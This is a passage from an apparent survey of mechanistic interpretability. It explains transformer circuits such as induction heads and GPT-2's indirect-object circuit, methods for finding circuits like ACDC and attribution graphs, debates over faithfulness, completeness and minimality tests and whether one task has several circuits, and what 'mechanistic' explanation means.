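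logits = direct path + path through head 1 + path through head 2 + …

The direct path uses only the current token, and helps to predict "Obama" after "Barack". Each head's path contains two parts, which Elhage and colleagues also called circuits:

- The QK (query-key) circuit gives a score for each pair of tokens, which determines how strongly the head attends from one to the other.
- The OV (output-value) circuit gives the effect on every logit of attending to a given token.

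These circuits explain some odd behaviour. If a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit promotes "mind" and "bay" whichever word the head attends from. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each circuit is a table of 2.5 billion numbers. Elhage and colleagues say that no algorithmic mystery remains in a one-layer model, but that there is far too much detail for anyone to grasp at once.

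With two layers, one head can use what another has written. The main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model can predict "ley" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about the first "Durs" to the position of the "ley" after it.
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Durs" attends to that "ley", because its position now carries the information that "Durs" came before it.
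3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of "ley".

Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary patterns of language are no help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier. The weights also fit the explanation, since the QK circuit tended to match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit tended to copy them. This finding relied on a summary statistic that the researchers considered strong evidence but not proof.

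This circuit's nodes are attention heads, and its edges are products of weight matrices. Researchers have explained its algorithm, and the circuit isn't limited to one kind of sentence.

In a July 2025 note for Anthropic, Olah restated this work in terms of features, which researchers had no way to extract from superposition in 2021. For any feature X, he defines prev(X), meaning that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which makes the model produce an output that triggers X. The heads then do the following:

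- A copying head's OV circuit turns X into say(X).
- A previous-token head's OV circuit turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one, and its OV circuit turns the feature it finds there into say(X).

X no longer has to be a single token, and the nodes are features again, as in the vision work. The note describes what Olah expects these matrices to look like but reports no measurements.

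### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a complete language model with 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

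A simple algorithm can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads in seven classes implement it.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
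| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", use these signals to stop the name movers attending to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

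The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to a chosen later component with what it sends when the model is given a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured the change in the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Separate experiments tested the role of each class of head. For example, each name mover's OV circuit placed the name it read among its top five output tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

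The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for that name's position. With both signals intact, the logit gap was 3.55 in favour of the correct name. Reversing only the name signal reduced the gap to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model relied more on position.

The algorithm also led to a successful prediction. If the model rejects names that appear twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name from 0.7 per cent to 23 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

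The nodes here are attention heads at particular token positions, and the edges are the effects of one head on another. Wang and colleagues point out that this is coarser than the 2020 version, in which the nodes are features. In their introduction, they define a circuit as a subgraph that is "human-understandable and responsible for completing the task", but their formal definition requires only that the subgraph be responsible for some behaviour.

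In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. Researchers still use it as a reference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly to compare its findings with the known circuit. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 can describe the circuit when asked, but makes errors. For example, it describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the logit of "John", whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect attention.

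### Automatic pruning

Finding the 26 heads took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher chooses the nodes (usually attention heads and MLPs), prompts that show the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold. ACDC then prunes the graph:

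1. Start at the output and take one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace the activation that travels along this edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions now differ from the original ones. If the difference has grown by less than the threshold, remove the edge permanently.
4. Repeat for the other edges, working back towards the input.

With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases the difference from 0.10 to 0.105, but keeps it if the difference would rise to 0.15. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Of about 32,000 edges, ACDC kept 68, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

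The circuit ACDC finds depends on its settings. On the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit gap as its measure. This makes sense, since removing heads that lower the correct answer's logit doesn't lower the score. With the difference in predictions as the measure, it found them only at very small thresholds.

ACDC doesn't show what the remaining parts do. Conmy and colleagues leave that for later and already call the subgraph a circuit: "After successfully isolating a subgraph, one has found a circuit." Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, similarly describe a circuit as the smallest subgraph that behaves like the whole model on a task. They add that earlier papers defined the graph, the task and the required similarity differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes ACDC as pruning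 until an "interpretable circuit remains", but no step of the algorithm checks whether the result is interpretable.

### Sparse feature circuits

Attention heads and MLPs often do several unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the latents of sparse autoencoders as nodes instead. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, so the graph also includes error nodes for what the latents left out.

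Testing every latent separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects. The simplest estimate is

effect of a node ≈ gradient × (activation on prompt B − activation on prompt A)

The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes with the node's activation. If prompt A is "The teacher" and prompt B is "The teachers", the score could be the model's preference for "are" over "is". A latent with a gradient of 0.3 and an activation that rises from 0 to 2 has an estimated effect of 0.6. The researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, which was more accurate in early layers. They estimated the effects of edges in a similar way and kept only nodes and edges above chosen thresholds.

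One circuit concerned sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not "managers". Some latents detected whether the main subject was singular or plural. Others detected the start of the clause that interrupts the sentence and helped carry the information about the subject to the end of that clause, where further latents promoted the matching verb forms. The circuit had 86 nodes because Marks and colleagues had set a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable. It accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

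Labelling the parts of a circuit can be useful even without knowing the full algorithm it implements. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. Ablating the latents in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to profession raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. They also produced circuits for thousands of other behaviours with no human involvement.

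### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called circuit tracing, which produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the method and provide an open implementation. It works in four steps:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which predict MLP outputs using sparse latents. Add error nodes for the difference between the predicted and actual outputs.
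2. Run the prompt, and freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
3. Calculate how much each node contributes directly to each later one.
4. Remove the least influential nodes and edges, then label the remaining latents and group similar ones together.

Freezing makes the third step exact because it turns a latent's input into a weighted sum of earlier nodes' activations, from which researchers can calculate each node's contribution. But these contributions are exact only for this replacement model on this prompt. The original model uses MLP neurons instead of transcoder latents, and its attention patterns change with the text. Researchers therefore have to check the graph by intervening on the original model.

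The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention patterns and adds the explanations to the graph. If a large share of the contributions comes from error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

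Hanna and colleagues use "circuit" in two ways. They call the complete attribution graph a "feature circuit", but also say that labelling and grouping can turn an attribution graph into an "interpretable circuit".

### What changed

| Version | Nodes | Edges | Inputs covered | Must someone explain the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision circuits, 2020 | Neurons or directions | Weights between adjacent layers | All images | Not by definition, but this was the aim |
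| Attention-only transformers, 2021 | Tokens and attention heads | Products of weight matrices | Any text | Not by definition, but this was the aim |
| Indirect-object circuit, 2022 | Attention heads at token positions | Effects of one head on another | Sentences from 15 templates | Yes in one definition, no in the other |
| ACDC, 2023 | Usually attention heads and MLPs | Connections that survive pruning | Prompts for one task | No |
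| Sparse feature circuits, 2024 | Autoencoder latents and error nodes | Estimated effects | Usually prompts for one task | No |
| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Tokens, transcoder latents, error nodes and logits | Direct contributions in a replacement model | One prompt | No, though labelling usually follows |

The first change was that edges came to depend on activations as well as weights. In the curve circuit, an edge is a weight, so it exists whether or not the image contains a curve. In an attribution graph, an edge also depends on the earlier node's activation. For example, a latent with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a later latent contributes 1.5 to it. On a prompt where the earlier latent is inactive, it contributes nothing, and the edge is missing from the graph even though the weight is the same.

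When a method compares two sets of prompts, the choice of comparison also affects what counts as part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to output, but keeps the information that the next word should be a name. Their circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" instead of "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

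Circuits also came to cover fewer inputs. Induction heads work on almost any repeated text, including random tokens, while Wang and colleagues' circuit describes one type of sentence. A component's role in a narrow task can differ from its usual one. Induction heads usually predict the token that followed the current one last time, but in the indirect-object circuit they signal that a name has appeared before. The narrower description might not hold even for similar sentences. When Wang and colleagues added a second mention of Mary, the S-inhibition heads also attended to it, which their analysis didn't cover. Narrow tasks do let researchers study large models, whose behaviour on all inputs is currently too complex to explain.

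Finally, researchers began to use "circuit" for a list of important components, with or without an explanation of what they do. The older meaning is still in use. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as "features linked by weights" and, in the next sentence, as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. The curve circuit fits the first definition, but it doesn't correspond to any task the model was trained on. A subgraph found by ACDC fits the second, though it may contain no identified features.

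Some of these changes reversed earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition went back to using the weights, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) went back to using neurons.

### Is an unexplained subgraph a circuit?

Suppose ACDC returns 200 edges that reproduce a model's behaviour on some task, and nobody can work out what they do. These edges are a circuit by Conmy and colleagues' definition, and also by the one Hanna and colleagues gave in 2024, if no smaller subgraph reproduces the behaviour. The electronics in a device are a circuit before anyone has reverse-engineered them, and it would be odd if part of a neural network became a circuit only when someone understood it. Some researchers also treat interpretability as a property that a circuit may or may not have. The title *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) would be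 redundant if all circuits were interpretable by definition.

The other answer follows from Wang and colleagues' requirement that a circuit be "human-understandable". The whole model is a subgraph of itself and reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, but nobody would count it as a discovery. Requiring the subgraph to be small helps, but pruning can produce a small one without identifying a mechanism. Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC and two other pruning methods to "reset" networks, which lacked the trained model's ability to continue repeated sequences. In some settings, the other two methods still found subgraphs that scored fairly well, which Conmy and colleagues took as a sign that these methods were more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

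However, requiring a complete explanation would exclude the standard example, the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues didn't know why its S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLPs running but didn't include them in the circuit, although GPT-2 could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP after the first. If this circuit counts as explained, then a circuit can be partly explained, and researchers who require an explanation have to say how much is enough.

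## Tests for whether a subgraph is a circuit

Even researchers who are willing to call an unexplained subgraph a circuit want evidence that it accounts for the model's behavior on a task. Wang and colleagues proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria when they presented their circuit of 26 attention heads. The formulas for these criteria don't always match the ordinary meanings of the words, and several very different subgraphs can satisfy all three.

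### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

All three criteria use a score, F. For the indirect-object task, F(C) is the average gap between the logits of the correct and the wrong name when researchers ablate everything outside the subgraph C. If M is the whole model, and C∖K is what remains of C after removing the components in K, the criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C. The circuit and the model should stay alike when both lose the same parts.
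- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each component should matter, if only once certain others are gone.

GPT-2's average gap was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, hence the often-quoted figure of 87 per cent. A full test of completeness would have required trying about 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tried only some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. The circuit did pass the minimality test, though the threshold was low: every head changed the gap by at least 1 per cent of its original size.

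The faithfulness formula compares only averages, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful by this measure without matching the model on any individual prompt. For example, if the model's gap is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on every prompt, and the model's score is the larger of the two outputs. An ablated head outputs 0.

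| Circuit | F(C) | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A only | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B only | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

Removing either head alone doesn't change the model's score, so someone who ablated heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A circuit containing only one of the heads is faithful but not complete. If K contains A, removing K drops the circuit "A only" to 0, while the model still scores 1 because of B. The pair is minimal according to the formula, because A matters once B is gone, but it isn't minimal in the ordinary sense, since either head alone is enough to produce the same score.

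GPT-2 has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated its name mover heads, the gap fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its gap was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it matched the model much less well when they removed random heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the circuit and the model. Niels and Iván, who analysed the three criteria during a training programme for AI safety researchers, think one can argue either way about whether a circuit must include its backups.

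Niels and Iván also describe a model in which one component does the whole task, while two others output +1 and −1 and cancel out. Removing only one of the pair makes the answer wrong, so the circuit of all three components is faithful, complete and minimal, but so is the first component alone. A circuit of the first component and the +1 component counts as incomplete, and removing the +1 component makes it complete. The result also depends on how one draws the graph, because if the same model is drawn with the cancelling pair as a single node, the larger circuit is no longer minimal. Niels and Iván argue that a minimality test should consider removing groups of components, not just single ones.

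### A component that always outputs 3

Suppose a model adds a head's output, which is 1 or −1, to the output of a component that always gives 3. The model answers "Mary" if the total is above 3 and "John" otherwise.

Setting the constant component to zero (zero ablation) leaves a total of 1 or −1, so the model always answers "John" and the component looks essential. Mean ablation replaces the component's value of 3 with its average, which is also 3, so the output doesn't change and the component looks irrelevant. Both results are correct because the model needs the 3, but the 3 carries no information about which name to choose.

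In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found a similar case in a Tracr model, a tiny transformer that researchers compile from a program instead of training. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare three methods of finding circuits, and counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. The edge is necessary under zero ablation, but the three methods instead replaced activations with values from other inputs. Replacing the edge's value this way changes nothing, so the comparison wrongly penalized the methods for leaving it out. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the correct answer and had every method score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

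### How the method changes the score

Miller and colleagues also retested the indirect-object circuit with different kinds of ablation. Researchers have to choose the size of the components, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier papers they reviewed made all the same choices.

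Wang and colleagues described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially, to a median well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full GPT-2 did. Ablating at every token position, not just those outside the circuit, lowered the score. Using values from another prompt instead of averages also lowered it, though this difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.

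A circuit's score also depends on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200, which average to 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. The other order gave their circuit much higher scores, and scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

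In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice between nodes and edges can also inflate a circuit's measured accuracy. A search may select only one of a head's many outgoing edges, but some researchers then test the circuit with all of that head's outgoing edges intact. In experiments on a copying task, this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than when only the selected edges remained. A circuit that consists of edges should therefore be tested by ablating all the other edges, as Miller and colleagues also recommend.

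For other choices, Miller and colleagues think there is often no correct answer, because the ablation method helps to define the task. For example, the indirect-object circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all if it is tested with zero ablation, but not if it is tested with mean ablation. This doesn't justify every difference between methods, though. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and it's hard to see how that number could be part of the task.

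### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often. They allowed the circuit to win on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts.
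- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should have more effect than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The indirect-object circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a range of years, were in GPT-2. The other two were in small transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

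| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, because the test counts how often the model scores higher, not by how much. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also hard to interpret, since a circuit passes unless the data provide evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

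The indirect-object and greater-than circuits both failed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges in the first and about half of those in the second with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's edges, presumably because a random circuit of that size usually lacks some important edges.

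A common test is to ablate a circuit and measure how much the model's performance drops, but a large drop is not enough to show that the circuit is a good one. For both GPT-2 circuits, ablating the entire model reduced performance less than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from altered prompts, though not with zero ablation.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers have often judged a new method for finding circuits by how closely its circuits match those people found by hand. The usual measure is intersection over union, the number of shared components (or edges) divided by the number that appear in either circuit. A circuit can score high on this measure and still not work. If information has to pass through ten edges in a row, a circuit with only nine of them scores 0.9 but cannot carry the information from start to end.

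Hanna and colleagues showed that this matters in practice by studying edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. Earlier work had found that its circuits overlap heavily with handmade ones. But its circuits for the indirect-object task levelled off at about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its normal performance. Circuits based on actually patching each edge quickly exceeded 0.8. On subject–verb agreement, when the method selected 100 or 200 edges, they formed only disconnected pieces, so nothing was left after Hanna and colleagues removed those.

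They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (such as "gems" for diamonds) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't predict this difference. The difference probably arose because the category circuit was much larger. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.87), but mainly because circuits with almost no overlap rarely worked on each other's tasks.

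### Several circuits for one task

The usual methods of finding circuits can't reveal whether a task has more than one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods average each edge's score over all the prompts and return a single subgraph, without checking whether the model processes every prompt in the same way.

In networks small enough to check every possibility, the criteria often don't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logical functions and listed all the candidate explanations. They found multiple circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, multiple valid interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed tests of causal abstraction.

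A network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose it has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and does so whenever h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.3:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we count each neuron as "on" above 0.5, h₁ detects that at least one input is 1, and h₂ detects that both are. If we count h₁ as on above 0.9 and h₂ as on above 0.1, they swap roles. Under either interpretation, the network outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both are.

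We can distinguish the two interpretations by running the network on 0 and 1 while replacing h₁ with its value from the run on 1 and 1. Then h₁ − h₂ is 0.8, so the output is still 1. This fits the first interpretation, since h₁ was already on. Under the second, the change turns on the neuron for "both", so the output should have been 0. However, Méloux and colleagues show that several candidates can pass such tests.

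Larger models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for an indirect-object circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges. (Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.) When Chen and colleagues kept either circuit and set all other edges to zero, GPT-2 still chose the correct name every time. When they ablated either circuit instead, it did slightly worse than guessing. Across 20 such circuits, only 11 edges appeared in every one.

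Those 11 edges were enough to choose the correct name more than 90 per cent of the time, so the circuits may have more in common than their overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues reduced them further, to a path of three edges that reached 86.7 per cent alone:

input → first MLP → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output

Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Ablating one edge at a time would suggest that none of them matters, as with the two heads that do the same job.

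This path probably works differently from the intact GPT-2. With every other edge set to zero, the head has no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to all tokens equally. It is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. Because "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, the head lowers the logit for "John" more, which leaves "Mary" as the answer. If this explanation is right, the path's answer depends on how often each name appears. But in the intact model, this head attends to "Mary" and makes the correct answer less likely. A subgraph can therefore give the right answers through a process that exists only because of the ablation.

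Chen and colleagues argue that even this small core isn't essential, because they found good circuits without its three edges when they treated sentences that mention "Mary" first and sentences that mention "John" first as separate tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Within each group the answer is always in the same place, so a circuit could output the first name, or the second, without working out which one is repeated. On the undivided task, removing all three edges from circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and when they banned the edges during the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent.

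Zero ablation also seems to exaggerate the disagreement between circuits. Chen and colleagues ran the pruning algorithm ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it considered heads within a layer. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 edges (about a seventh of the average) appeared in every run. With values from altered prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 (about half) appeared in every run, so the circuit still depended on the order.

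### Different edges, same mechanism

Two circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears in the text, "A B C" appears again later, and the model has to predict "D". They divided tokens into four groups by how common they were in the training text, and added a mixed group for comparison. They ran ACDC three times per group on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

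The circuits differed between groups, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences may not mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways, because edges found only for one group also improved performance on the others, and repeated runs on the same group differed too. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups also left the computation intact.

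Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six models, direct ablations showed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the tests then found differences in both the edges and what the edges did. Their negative result for copying is therefore fairly convincing, though it doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or between features within one component.

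### Ways to choose between circuits

Stricter interventions can rule out some candidate circuits. Causal scrubbing, for example, separates every path from input to output, so researchers can test the exact route that information takes. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues think the method is often impractical.

Researchers can also require a circuit to match more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the objective only required circuits to choose the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06. When it required them to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 0.34. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from using too weak an objective. However, the stricter objective produced circuits that were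 about 50 per cent larger, and some of their extra edges may be unrelated to choosing between the names.

"Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 sequence of blog posts, tries further criteria on a tiny network trained on the same logical function as the example above. The outputs of two leading candidates remained hard to tell apart, even on noisy and unusual inputs. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, runs the network on a normal and a corrupted input and swaps activations between the runs, either inside the candidate circuit or in the rest of the network. Several candidates got perfect scores on the tests that focused on the circuit. The tests that focused on the rest of the network favoured one set of neurons, because they could detect whether anything outside it still mattered. But candidates with different sets of edges between those neurons all tied, and the post suggests examining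 the weights to decide between them.

Benchmarks make methods easier to compare by using the same tasks and measures for all of them. MIB (2025), for example, gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of Hanna and colleagues' method has the best average result on it. Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks like this assume there is only one smallest circuit. A high score is still evidence that a method finds small, faithful circuits, but not that those circuits are the only ones.

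Another response is to accept several circuits. Chen and colleagues recommend treating each one as a valid implementation of the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running a search repeatedly and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Keeping the most common edges works well if the circuits share a mechanism, as they seem to in the copying task. It is riskier if a model has two separate mechanisms and the search usually finds the same one.

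### What "we found the circuit" can mean

Without further evidence, "we found the circuit for indirect objects" can mean that a set of edges in GPT-2 reaches a given score on chosen prompts when researchers replace everything else using a chosen method. This is a substantial finding if random subgraphs of the same size do much worse. But other subgraphs might score as well, and the model might not normally rely on this one. Finding different edges for two tasks also doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms.

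Stronger claims need other kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues tested the role of each class of heads and correctly predicted that mentioning Mary twice would cause errors. A high faithfulness score alone wouldn't have led to that prediction. The evidence required also depends on how the circuit will be used. One faithful circuit may be enough to study one way a model can produce an answer, but preventing that answer would require finding every circuit that could take over.

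## "Mechanistic" as a kind of explanation

Researchers who look for features and circuits usually call their work mechanistic interpretability. In its technical use, "mechanistic" refers to a kind of explanation, which researchers have defined in several ways. These definitions differ on whether common methods such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders count as mechanistic.

### Saliency maps and the origin of the term

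Chris Olah coined the term to set his work on circuits apart from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output. For an image classifier, the simplest saliency map scores each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the score for a label such as "dog" changes as the pixel changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, quote Olah recalling that many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of these maps. One told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", and Olah wanted a way to persuade such people to give his work a second look.

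Saliency maps can't show how a network arrives at its output. Suppose one network multiplies two inputs, x and y, directly, while another calculates (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which also equals xy. When x is 3 and y is 2, the gradient is 2 for x and 3 for y in both networks. The maps are identical because they depend only on how the output varies with the input, and the networks differ only in their intermediate steps. A saliency map also describes a network's behaviour only near a single input, as Olah noted in 2022.

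*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it affected the classification, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and to predict for other labelled objects.

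### Reverse engineering

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability appeared in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which described it as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". The paper compared this to recovering a program's source code, a comparison Olah developed further in 2022.

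This definition sets a goal but doesn't specify methods or how much evidence researchers need. A 2024 workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, kept the goal and added that researchers often pursue it "by examining the weights and activations". Saphra and Wiegreffe think such wording helped the term spread to any inspection of a network's internals, whether or not it leads to an algorithm. They say this may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting it.

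### Three degrees of strictness

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow and a broad technical sense of "mechanistic", and describe a third that is stricter than both. From strictest to loosest, research is mechanistic if it:

- gives a complete causal path from the model's input to its output, by way of its intermediate representations, as Geiger, Mueller and their colleagues have advocated
- discovers causal mechanisms at intermediate layers that explain at least part of how the input leads to the output (the narrow sense)
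- describes anything about the model's internals, including its weights or activations (the broad sense).

A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some variables in a causal model (the causes) into others (their effects). Induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, meet the narrow definition but not the strictest one. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that to give a complete path for an input such as "ABABA", researchers would also have to explain how the model identifies a repeating two-token pattern and how attending to the earlier Bs leads it to predict another. The strictest definition excludes most early work on mechanistic interpretability, and few researchers had adopted it by 2024.

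A complete path may also be too long to be useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological research which found that people prefer explanations that include causal mechanisms, but give only the causes closest to the outcome in their own explanations. Researchers can instead shorten an explanation of a neural network through causal abstraction, which leaves out detail at every step but can still cover the whole path from input to output.

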